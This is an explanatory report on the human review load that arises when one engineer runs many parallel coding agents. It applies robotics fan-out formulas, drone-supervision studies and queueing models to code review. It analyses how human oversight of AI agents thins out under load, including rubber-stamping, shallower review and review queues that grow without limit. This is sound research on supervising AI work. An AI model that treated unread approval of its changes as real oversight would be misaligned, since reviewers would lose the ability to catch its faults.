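# Human review load when one engineer runs many parallel coding agents

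## From pair programming to background agents that open pull requests

Code review is the practice of having a second person read a change to a program before the change goes into use. It is routine at most software companies and in many open-source projects. For years it depended on engineers writing code slowly enough for their colleagues to read it. Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run programs and tests, and work through a software task in many steps. Since 2025 an engineer has been able to start several of them, turn to something else, and return to a set of finished changes awaiting approval, but people read no faster than before. Researchers and companies now disagree about how much of this code a person still needs to read, and about what a team loses when nobody reads it.

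### One change from task to production

In an invented example, an online shop wrongly adds sales tax to gift cards. A customer complains, and someone at the company records the fault as an issue, an entry in the team's list of work. The shop's code is kept in a repository, a shared store that keeps the past versions of every file. The engineer who takes the issue opens a branch, a separate line of versions where she can work without affecting anyone else. She changes fifteen lines in the file that calculates tax and writes a test, a small program that buys a gift card and checks that the tax is zero. The diff lists the lines that differ between her branch and the main version, with the old lines beside the new.

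She then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge her branch into the main version. Her new test runs automatically, along with the hundreds that colleagues wrote earlier, which may reveal whether the repair has broken something else. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that at Google, a failed check stops the change unless the developer explicitly overrides it.

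The change then goes to human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The change's author or a software tool selects one or more reviewers, who read the diff and attach comments to particular lines. The author replies or revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. Once they accept, the engineer merges the branch into the main version, and the company deploys that version to production, the servers that customers use. If the checkout page then fails, someone reverts the merge by making a further change that undoes it.

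The revert rate, the share of merged changes that engineers later undo, is a coarse measure of the faults that passed review. It excludes faults that a team fixes with a new change instead of a revert, and faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### From autocomplete to several agents at once

In pair programming, two people share a screen, and one types while the other watches and comments. GitHub introduced Copilot in 2021 as an "AI pair programmer". It proposed the next line or the next few, and the engineer accepted or ignored them. Chat assistants followed, and engineers could ask them for a whole function and paste it in. With both tools, engineers saw each piece of code as they added it to the file, so whoever opened the pull request had at least seen what was in it.

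In February 2025, GitHub added an agent mode to the editor, and the AI company Anthropic released Claude Code, which works from the command line. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed in April. These agents choose which files to open, make the edits, run the tests and try again when the tests fail. The agent now does the typing, while the engineer watches and can interrupt at any step, much as the second member of a pair would.

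The larger change came in May 2025 with background agents, which work unattended and return a finished change. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), dated May 16, announced an agent that ran each task in its own isolated copy of the repository, typically for one to thirty minutes, and could then propose a pull request. At launch, users could not redirect it while it worked. OpenAI acknowledged that delegating a task took longer than editing interactively, but engineers did not have to wait while the agent ran. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches research preview of Codex AI software engineering agent for developers*, OpenAI's product head told reporters that the company's engineers used it "like a morning to-do list". On May 19, GitHub (2025) released an agent to which an engineer could assign one or more issues, as they would to a colleague. It ran the project's tests and then tagged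 the engineer for review.

Both companies kept human review in place. OpenAI said it was essential for users to review all agent-written code before integrating it, and GitHub left its branch protections in force, which let a team block changes to the main version until someone approves them. OpenAI's announcement also recommended giving well-scoped tasks to multiple agents at once, but it did not discuss how one person would find time to review all the resulting code.

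Later releases made it easier to run agents in parallel. GitHub's *Agents page for Copilot coding agent in public preview* (July 2025) introduced a single page for starting tasks and following their progress. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (October 2025) introduced parallel tasks across several repositories, with automatic PRs; the service left preview in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (February 2, 2026) described agents that handled projects lasting "hours, days, or weeks", and said that the core challenge had moved from what agents can do to how people direct and supervise them. The app could also start agents on a schedule, with no one present, and place the results in a review queue.

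Running agents in parallel is now taught to beginners. *GitHub Copilot app for Beginners* (Cinnamon, 2026), published in September, is a three-minute introduction to it. Companies also build their own systems. InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes one at Inkitt, an online fiction publisher, that turns requests for small, low-risk tasks into draft PRs. A person must still approve each PR before it is merged.

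Many engineers evidently go back and forth with a background agent before it delivers, rather than leaving it unattended. In June 2026 data from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, about a third of cloud-agent conversations with a single turn led to a PR, compared with more than four in five of those with twelve or more turns. Better tools can help engineers work this way with more agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Hosn (2026) gave 16 participants a planning screen and a dashboard for their agents. With these aids, they completed 63% more tickets in short coding tasks and supervised, on average, one more agent at peak than they did without them, but their sense of control and of success in redirecting the agents did not improve significantly.

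The biggest difference is that fewer people understand each change closely. In the gift-card case, both the author and the reviewer had read the fifteen lines by the time they were merged. When an agent writes them, the engineer who assigned the task may be the only reader, and Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that this engineer is often the first human to see the code. A human author could explain which alternatives she had rejected and why. An agent may reason in a similar way, but the tools usually discard that reasoning once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to work out the purpose of the change as well as check it.

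### Finding faults and spreading knowledge

The two main purposes of code review are to catch faults before they reach customers and to make sure more than one person knows how each part of the system works. Most engineers name the first when asked, but research from before coding agents suggests that review was worse at catching faults than they thought.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied teams at Microsoft in 2012 by observing 17 developers, surveying 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classifying 570 review comments. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those dealt with small logic errors, such as an overlooked unusual input. About twice as many comments, 29%, proposed improvements to style, readability or tidiness. At Google, Sadowski and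 colleagues surveyed 44 engineers about a recent change, and only 2 said that the review comments had found a bug.

Teams may lose more than a little by reviewing less. One comment that stops a security hole is worth many about variable names, but a count of comments treats them alike. Review also affects authors before any reviewer opens the file. In a study at the network-equipment company Cisco, authors had annotated their own changes for the reviewer in about 15% of reviews, and those reviews turned up very few defects. The investigators examined 300 of them and concluded that the authors had found the faults themselves while explaining the change, a step an engineer skips by forwarding an agent's PR unread.

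The evidence on the second job is thinner, because learning is hard to observe. Only 12 of the 570 Microsoft comments explicitly passed on knowledge, but a reviewer who learns something by reading has no reason to write it down. Sadowski and colleagues instead counted the files that each Google developer had edited or reviewed. The total was clearly larger than the number edited, and it grew with time at the company. Having opened a file is weak proof of understanding it, but the result fits the original purpose of review at Google. An early employee described that purpose as making developers write code that others could understand, and also expected review to ensure that more than one person knew each piece of code.

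Finding defects and learning the code, the two jobs of review, depend on each other. Bacchelli and Bird found that understanding the change was the reviewers' main difficulty, and that finding defects required more understanding than any other aim of review. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. A team that stops learning its code through review may therefore become worse at finding defects later, even if it goes back to reading every line.

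### How fast people can read code with care

The most widely quoted figures come from the Cisco study, in which 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. Jason Cohen, who presented the study to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, had founded Smart Bear, which sold the review software the developers used. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* advises reviewing 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Above 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer is probably not looking at the code at all. Conley adds in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that reviewers who exceeded 450 lines an hour found defects at a below-average rate in 87% of cases.

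These limits are less exact than they look. They are based on the number of defects found per thousand lines, which also falls when a large change is mostly routine code with few defects. The totals work out to an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the advised maximum. Either a few very large reviews raised the average, or Cisco's developers regularly took on more code than they could read well, long before coding agents.

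Separate research points to an even slower pace. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed records from developers trained in the Personal Software Process, in which they review their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects they removed, even after allowing for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, they caught more than half of the defects in their own code but still missed nearly half.

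Google's engineers worked well within such limits. Across about nine million changes between 2014 and 2016, the median change was 24 lines long, and most changes had one reviewer. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and, in a separate five-week sample, spent 2.6 hours a week on review. In Newman and colleagues' survey at another large software company in the summer of 2026, the median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week. The figures are only loosely comparable because Google measured activity in its review tool, while the survey relied on respondents' own estimates and went only to people who had recently commented on a PR.

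### What the main measures capture

The research on agents and review relies on a handful of terms, each of which stands for something that is hard to observe directly.

| Term | Meaning | Usual measures | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review load | The number or volume of changes that reach one reviewer in a given time | PRs or changed lines per reviewer per week | Difficulty: a renamed variable and a new payment rule can have the same line count |
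| Review depth | How closely a person examines a change | Written comments, time spent, revisions requested | Silent reading, and conversations away from the review tool |
| Rubber-stamping | Approving a change without examining it enough to notice a serious fault | Silent approvals (no comment), or approvals that come too fast for anyone to have read the diff | Whether the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing to say |
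| Understanding debt | The growing gap between what a system does and what the people responsible for it understand | Comprehension tests, time needed to diagnose a fault, self-reports | Knowledge of the system as a whole, which a team may need only during a failure |

At Google, most changes received no comment beyond the approval itself during a period when changes were small and developers were satisfied with review. A high share of silent approvals is therefore weak evidence that review is failing. A rise within one team, on changes of similar size and risk, is much stronger evidence.

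The opposite measure, the share of PRs with a substantive review (a human review with at least one written comment), is also flawed because it counts trivial comments. Some of the Microsoft developers complained of colleagues who commented on formatting but missed security problems in the same change. Researchers also have to separate human comments from those of automated reviewers, AI systems that read proposed changes and report faults or approve them. Otherwise, a team that installs one will appear to review more deeply while its people read less.

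Osmani says review used to keep up with writing, without anyone planning for it, because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. At the Cisco pace of 400 lines an hour, an engineer whose agents deliver 400 lines a day needs one hour to read them properly, and one whose agents deliver 4,000 needs ten. If output per engineer rises and reading speed does not, a team can let finished work wait, spend more of its day reading, read faster and notice less, pass part of the reading to automated reviewers, or merge some changes that no person has opened. It can also run fewer agents and forgo some of the output it adopted them for.

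## How many unmanned vehicles one operator can supervise

Robotics researchers studied the same shortage of attention about twenty years before coding agents appeared. At the time, a single unmanned aircraft needed several operators, and the researchers wanted one person to be able to supervise several aircraft or search robots. They produced a short formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep usefully at work. Later experiments showed why the formula usually overestimates that number.

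### Neglect time and interaction time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes a very simple robot. The operator gives it a compass heading and a distance, and it drives until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle. The operator can ignore it while it drives, but once it stops, it achieves nothing until it gets a new heading. More capable robots gradually become less effective the longer the operator ignores them.

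Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without human attention. To measure it, researchers choose a minimum level of performance and time how long the machine stays above it. Interaction time is how long a person must attend to the machine before it can work alone again. Both depend on the setting as well as the machine, since a robot will reach a tree sooner in a dense forest than in a meadow.

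Over one full cycle, a robot occupies the operator for the interaction time and leaves them free for the neglect time. It therefore takes up this share of the operator's attention:

attention demand = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If one robot takes a tenth of the operator's time, ten identical robots take all of it. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the attention demand:

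fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a drone that photographs building walls can fly for nine minutes on one instruction, and its operator then needs one minute to check its position and choose the next wall. Fan-out is (9 + 1) / 1, or 10 drones. If better software doubles the neglect time to 18 minutes, fan-out rises to 19. A better control screen that halves the interaction time to 30 seconds also raises fan-out to 19, because only the ratio of the two times matters.

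The two times are not independent, however. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the robot needed more attention overall. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, which raises fan-out but delays the work. A high fan-out therefore shows that one operator can attend to many machines, but it is little evidence of how much those machines get done.

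### The version based on activity time

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a conference paper of 2004, wrote the formula differently:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, until it stops, finishes or receives another command. It can include time when the operator is still attending to the robot. A car, for example, moves while its driver steers, whereas a factory robot stands still while a technician sets it up. Olsen and Wood called the share of interaction time during which the machine is also working the overlap, and related the quantities as follows:

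activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

Dividing by interaction time gives a fan-out of neglect time / interaction time + overlap. When the overlap is one, as with the car, this matches the earlier formula. A car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one, meaning a person can drive only one car at a time. When the overlap is zero, the result is one lower than in the earlier formula. If the inspection drones hover while they wait for instructions, the activity-time version gives nine instead of ten because it doesn't count the drone hovering while the operator deals with it.

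### Races with simulated robots

Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood instead measured activity time and divided it by the average number of robots in motion when a person had more robots than they could use. They called the result interaction effort. If the formula is right, interaction effort should depend on the controls and stay the same when the robots become more capable.

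The first participants were paid students, some of whom didn't try very hard. The researchers then organized races with cash prizes. In each competition, eight people ran eight races, using up to 18 robots to find 10 targets in a maze that stayed hidden until a robot explored it. Simple robots stopped at any obstacle, bouncing robots tried to slide past it, and planning robots worked out a path around obstacles within a limited range.

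| Robot | Fan-out, dense maze | Interaction effort, dense maze | Fan-out, sparse maze | Interaction effort, sparse maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

More capable robots raised fan-out from about 1.5 to 5 in the dense maze, and the planning robots reached 9 in the sparse maze. Interaction effort did not differ significantly between the robots in either maze, as the formula predicts. A smaller display that forced people to scroll raised interaction effort with the planning robots by 26% and reduced their fan-out to just under 4.

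This support is indirect because Olsen and Wood calculated interaction effort from the formula they were testing. When they slowed the bouncing robots down in another competition, people kept 4.4 of them moving instead of 1.6, but interaction effort also rose, from about 2.5 to 3.5. Olsen and Wood attributed the rise to the extra time an operator with more robots spends checking on them all, deciding which needs help and recalling what that robot was doing. Interaction time measured with one or two machines is therefore too short for a prediction about ten.

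Olsen and Goodrich thought that catching up on a robot's situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Software can choose which robot the operator attends to next, but the operator still has to understand that robot's situation, which may take longer if they don't know why the software chose it. The software can also choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich compared the problem to a guard watching several security cameras on one screen. If the screen shows each camera in turn, a fast intruder can slip past between views. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, it will mostly show waving trees on a windy night.

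Giving operators a second task can measure their spare time more directly. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment by Crandall in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. When the robot was more autonomous, they solved many more problems and did slightly better on them. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues then used neglect tolerance, the same idea as neglect time, to study how operators could use this free time to manage more robots.

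### Vehicles that wait

The basic formula describes an operator who turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that people cannot do this, for two reasons. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two vehicles need help at once, one has to wait. The operator may also fail to notice that a vehicle needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell called a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

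Both problems arise with the inspection drones. Ten drones fill the operator's time perfectly only if they need help exactly one minute apart. If two need help in the same minute, one must wait, and the operator has no idle minute later to catch up. While helping one drone, the operator also isn't watching the other nine, and any of them could hover uselessly for a while before anyone notices.

Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to the formula:

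fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time is the time a vehicle spends in the queue plus the time its problem goes unnoticed. If each inspection drone waits an average of 30 seconds in the queue and 90 seconds unnoticed, its waiting time is two minutes. Fan-out is then 9 / (1 + 2) + 1, or 4 drones, compared with 10 with no waiting.

The correction also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the interaction time nearly doubled fan-out in the basic formula, but now raises it only from 4 to 4.6. An alarm that made the operator notice every stopped drone immediately would leave only the 30-second wait in the queue and raise fan-out to 7.

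The corrected formula is still approximate. It counts the time a vehicle waits as time the operator is busy, but an operator who has overlooked a drone may be idle. Queues also lengthen as the fleet grows, so a waiting time measured with four vehicles will be too short for twelve. Cummings and Mitchell presented the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

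### Four aircraft at four levels of automation

To find out how long vehicles wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated aircraft each. Nine were officers or officer cadets, and nine had some flying experience, though none had operated unmanned aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves toward targets and had to strike them within set time windows. The participants monitored the aircraft and rerouted them when threats or targets changed.

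The participants trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two half-hour sessions. One session contained 7 events that called for a new plan, and the other contained 13. Cummings and Mitchell divided the participants into groups of three, each with a different display:

- a table of times and targets;
- a color-coded timeline with the same information;
- the timeline with warnings about busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them;
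- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto.

Participants with the first three displays had to arm and fire the weapons themselves.

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the time aircraft spent waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The delay from these problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing and 82 seconds for dealing with an aircraft once the participant had selected it. In a typical case, a participant forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

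Including the waiting time lowered the estimated capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was 36% even when the software armed and fired the weapons automatically. Automation had removed much of the routine work, but participants still had to notice when the plan was wrong. Cummings and Mitchell also warned that people with too little to do can become bored and complacent, and therefore less aware.

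The participants who received suggestions struggled most in the harder session. They became absorbed in perfecting the future schedule, although fixing one predicted conflict sometimes created another, and they lost track of what the aircraft were currently doing. By the corrected formula, they were effectively controlling fewer than the four aircraft they had.

The ranking of the four displays is uncertain because only three people used each one. How long problems went unnoticed varied widely between participants, and the differences between displays were not statistically significant overall. The difference between the easier and harder sessions was much clearer. People left more problems unattended when more went wrong, even with the most automated display.

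The experiment could not measure how long a person takes to refocus after switching aircraft. The software recorded when a participant selected an aircraft, but not when they had remembered its situation well enough to begin solving the problem. Cummings and Mitchell counted this refocusing time as part of interaction time and called for more research on it.

### How busy an operator can be

Utilization is the share of time an operator spends working on tasks, including thinking about them. The basic fan-out formula assumes 100% utilization. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies, including one by Cummings and Guerlain, in which performance fell significantly once utilization passed 70%. Each inspection drone takes a tenth of the operator's time, so the 70% limit allows seven drones.

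The remaining 30% lets the operator handle two calls that arrive at once and check the vehicles that have not called. The limit is easier to apply than the waiting-time formula because it requires no record of when each problem began. It is also cruder, since an operator can be busy 60% of the time and still miss a stopped drone for several minutes.

In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person could control between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the operator has to do. Steering an aircraft by hand leaves little attention for a second one, but an operator who only sets destinations can manage several. A figure for vehicles per operator therefore means little without a description of the operator's tasks.

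Neglect time also depends on the operator's habits. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it without an operator, by placing a robot at random in a maze and timing how long it kept going. This gave much longer times than they saw in actual use, because operators redirected robots before the robots got stuck and gave them short, safe goals when they did not trust them with longer ones. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, splits neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how the person chooses to distribute attention. In three experiments, this model predicted fan-out more accurately than the older ones, which overestimated it. More autonomous robots raised the number a person could handle only as far as the person's attention matched what the robots could do.

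### Fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used the fan-out formula to choose fleet sizes below and above the predicted limit, then tested people with them. They built a headset display for supervising drones that inspect buildings. The pilot sees a miniature 3D model of the site with the drones moving around it, and can take control of any one of them.

The researchers first estimated how often a drone would need help. About every 526 seconds, the pilot would have to spend 5 seconds getting it to take off again after charging. In each seven-minute session, an average drone would also need 0.4 changes of route, at 51 seconds each, and 0.4 manual rescues after a problem such as losing its GPS signal, at 38 seconds each. Together, these made one interaction every 263 seconds, lasting 24.8 seconds on average. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives a fan-out of 10.6,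 so they tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

Each drone in this estimate takes up about 9.4% of the pilot's time, so five drones would take up 47%, ten would take up 94%, and fifteen would take up 141%. A pilot could supervise at most seven drones without exceeding the 70% limit.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, flew a simulated seven-minute inspection with each fleet size, in varying order. The researchers paused each flight three times, hid the display and asked questions such as which buildings had drones working on them and how many drones had stopped. They scored the answers from 0 to 1.

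| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of individual drones (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet, calculated | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Workload, as rated by pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

When the fleet grew from 5 to 10 drones, its output nearly doubled, but the pilots' awareness of individual drones dropped by about a quarter. Most of the loss of awareness occurred below the predicted limit of 10.6. A manager who looked only at output would have missed it. Awareness of the overall mission declined much less. With 10 drones, pilots could still tell fairly well how the inspection was going but knew less about which drones were in trouble.

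The drop in output per drone at 15 drones is harder to interpret, because some of it may have nothing to do with the pilot's attention. The site had only 532 points to inspect, so if each counts once, 15 drones could not have averaged more than about 35 points each, even with a perfect pilot. Olsen and Goodrich use the term "task saturation" for having too little work for the available machines.

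With 5 drones, the pilots stepped in more often, and one described rerouting drones to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, they relied more on the automation and mostly responded to alerts. One pilot said his priority with a large fleet was to keep everyone safe, because he had little attention left for improving the plan. Another said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it", and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

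Xu and colleagues regard 10.6 as an upper bound for reliable drones and 5 to 10 as more practical. In real flights, poor video and communication delays would probably lengthen each interaction, and drones would need help more often. The study tested only six pilots, who differed widely, so its estimate of the limit is imprecise. A seven-minute session is also too short to show how attention changes over a full shift.

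### One command for a whole group

In all these experiments, the operator dealt with vehicles one at a time, so the work grew with the size of the fleet. Lewis, Wang and Scerri compared this growth to computational complexity, which describes how the work in a calculation grows with the size of its input. The operator's effort rises in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, but it can rise faster if they have to coordinate. For example, when two robots push a box from different corners, the operator has to keep switching between them to hold it straight.

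One operator can supervise more vehicles by commanding them as a group. Telling a group to search a building takes one instruction, whether the group contains 10 robots or 100, and software divides up the work. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, which the defense company Northrop Grumman built for a US military research program. The operator chooses a tactic, and the software breaks it into simpler actions for each robot. In a field experiment in November 2021, one person controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

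The field experiment demonstrated that one person could command 174 vehicles, but commanding vehicles is different from knowing the condition of each, so that number is not comparable with the 5 to 10 drones in FleetScape. In the fan-out formula, a group that takes a single command is more like one large vehicle. Its neglect time is how long the whole group can work acceptably without attention, and an operator with four groups of 40 has four things to supervise.

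Perkins found that group commands were necessary for large teams but made it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual members. This loss of control matters more when one member can do more harm. A search team can lose a drone and still cover the area, but an armed aircraft with the wrong target is a serious failure even if the rest of the group performs well.

Two of the FleetScape pilots asked for a similar arrangement, with drones grouped by the building they were inspecting. Xu and colleagues saw the appeal but cautioned that one drone might have a low battery while its neighbors were fine. The software would still have to account for each drone's state and reliably alert the pilot to individual problems. They suggested giving priority to drones with two problems at once, such as a low battery and a lost GPS signal.

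### What US rules permit

US civil aviation rules are much stricter than the experiments might suggest. Section 107.35 of the federal rules for small commercial drones allows a pilot to operate only one aircraft at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver.

In 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, published by the Washington policy institute CSIS, companies would have to employ supervisors responsible for overall safety and flight coordinators who monitor individual flights. Pilot Institute, a training company, says one coordinator could monitor several drones at once.

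FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would evaluate plans to fly multiple drones case by case, and that riskier operations, including those with larger fleets, would need a more demanding certificate. Case-by-case approval fits the research better than a single limit on drones per operator, since a safe limit depends on the drones' reliability, the task and the display. The FAA would still have to decide what evidence of an operator's capacity to accept. Fleet output alone would be poor evidence, because in FleetScape it nearly doubled while pilots lost track of individual drones.

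The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule for White House review on July 10, 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under federal review on December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

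## The same arithmetic applied to one engineer and several coding agents

A coding agent has a neglect time and an interaction time, much as a robot does. Its neglect time is how long it runs unattended, from the engineer's instruction until it finishes, stops with a question or goes wrong. Its interaction time is the total time the engineer spends on the task, including writing the instruction, answering questions and reviewing the finished change. For a large change, review can take up most of the interaction time.

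### Longer runs and larger changes

As an illustration, suppose an engineer gives an agent a task that takes it 40 minutes and produces 50 changed lines. She spends 10 minutes instructing it and reviewing the result, so fan-out is (40 + 10) / 10, or 5 agents. A better agent works for 240 minutes and returns 300 lines, six times as much of both. If her instructing and reviewing also take six times as long, fan-out is (240 + 60) / 60, which is still 5. If she cuts the review so that her total stays at 10 minutes, fan-out rises to (240 + 10) / 10, or 25.

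| Unattended run | Engineer's time per change | Fan-out | Changes accepted per hour | Lines accepted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 | 6 | 300 |
| 240 minutes | 60 minutes | 5 | 1 | 300 |
| 240 minutes | 10 minutes | 25 | 6 | 1,800 |

With the better agent, she still accepts 300 lines an hour if each change takes 60 minutes of human work. If each change takes 10 minutes, she accepts 1,800, far above the 400 to 500 lines an hour that the Cisco study's guidelines allow.

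Longer runs therefore raise fan-out only if review time grows more slowly than output or the review becomes shallower. Review time can grow more slowly without making the review worse. For example, a change that renames one function in 300 places is quick to check, and good tests can check behavior that a reviewer would otherwise have to work out by reading the code. But the formula gives 25 whether she has found a faster way to check the code or has stopped checking it.

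A fan-out of 5 is the most the engineer could handle, because each agent takes a fifth of her time and five would take all of it. The 70% limit from the aircraft research would allow only three.

Many real runs are far shorter than 40 minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in interactive sessions, Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An engineer who needs 45 seconds to read and answer each 45-second run has a fan-out of 2.

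When the agent stopped on its own, it did so most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to ask for passwords or other access. Fuller instructions might prevent some of these stops, but the engineer would spend longer writing them.

Neglect time also depends on the user's habits, as it did with robots. New Claude Code users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had evidently replaced some step-by-step approval with interruptions.

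These run lengths date from early 2026, and people have since given agents larger tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an automated classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that individual customers gave OpenAI's Codex. The share of users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. These estimates are of human working time, not the agent's running time, but a task of that size is likely to leave more to review.

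### Changes that arrive while the reviewer is busy

The fan-out formula has no place for bad timing. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, does. In the simplest queue, changes arrive at random whether or not the reviewer is free, the reviewer takes them one at a time, and review times vary randomly around an average. The mean time a change waits before its review begins is:

mean wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

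Here u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average 10 minutes, a change waits about 23 minutes when the reviewer is busy 70% of the time, and 90 minutes at 90%. The reviewer receives only 29% more changes at 90% than at 70%, but the wait nearly quadruples. If reviews average an hour, the waits are 2 hours 20 minutes and 9 hours.

The formula stops working once the reviewer is busy 100% of the time, because the backlog then keeps growing for as long as the load lasts. Suppose a reviewer is busy 70% of the time and the load doubles, as load per reviewer did at one company with 28 months of records. The work would then need 140% of the reviewer's time, so even with a different schedule the reviewer couldn't do it all as thoroughly as before.

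*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, which multiplies this wait by (1 + c²) / 2, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. In the simplest queue, c is 1, and more uneven review times raise it. If nine reviews in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55, the average is still 10 minutes, but the wait at 90% utilization rises from 90 minutes to 146 because small changes have to wait behind the very large ones.

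Their model also counts the time people later spend repairing faults that passed review. Suppose a team takes an average of 60 minutes to make a change by hand, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. With an agent, the team takes 10 minutes to review each change, but one change in ten contains a fault that later takes five hours to repair. The average falls to 40 minutes. If the team was busy 70% of the time before, the mean wait still rises from 88 minutes to 106, because the occasional five-hour repair holds up all other work. If the team was busy 90% of the time, the mean wait falls from 338 minutes to 182, because the time saved leaves the team much further from overload.

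Bartolucci and Vivo also derive how a reviewer can minimize the combined harm from delay and errors. As the queue lengthens, each minute of checking holds up more work, so the reviewer should let more low-risk changes through unread and spend less time on the rest. Reviewing less closely under load is therefore not necessarily a sign of laziness or too much trust in the agent. The result is derived mathematically, without measurements of actual reviewers, and it assumes the reviewer can tell which changes are risky.

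### Agents that sit idle until the engineer is free

An engineer who directs five agents from five terminal windows has some protection from overload. An agent that has finished or asked a question does nothing more until she returns to it, so at most five items can be waiting for her. Queueing theorists call this a closed system, as opposed to the open system described earlier, in which changes keep arriving no matter how many are already waiting.

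If the 40-minute runs and 10-minute interactions vary randomly around those averages, five agents keep the engineer busy 80% of the time, and each waits about 12 minutes per task. In the simplest open queue, each change would wait 40 minutes for an equally busy reviewer. With ten agents, the engineer is busy 99% of the time and each agent waits about 50 minutes per task. She accepts 6 changes an hour instead of 4.8, so doubling the number of agents increases output by about a quarter.

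Idle agents are a minor expense compared with idle aircraft, and an engineer who sees several waiting has an obvious reason not to start another. Newer tools weaken that restraint. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock built one such system, Symphony, at OpenAI and describe it in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (2026). Symphony assigns an agent to every open task on a team's project board and restarts any agent that crashes or stalls. Agents can also add tasks when they find something to improve, although people decide whether to schedule those tasks.

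Symphony's specification caps the number of agents running at once. However, an agent's run can end with its task marked for human review. By default, a task with that status does not keep an agent assigned, so the next task can begin. Because the cap does not limit the number of finished changes awaiting review, the closed system becomes an open one.

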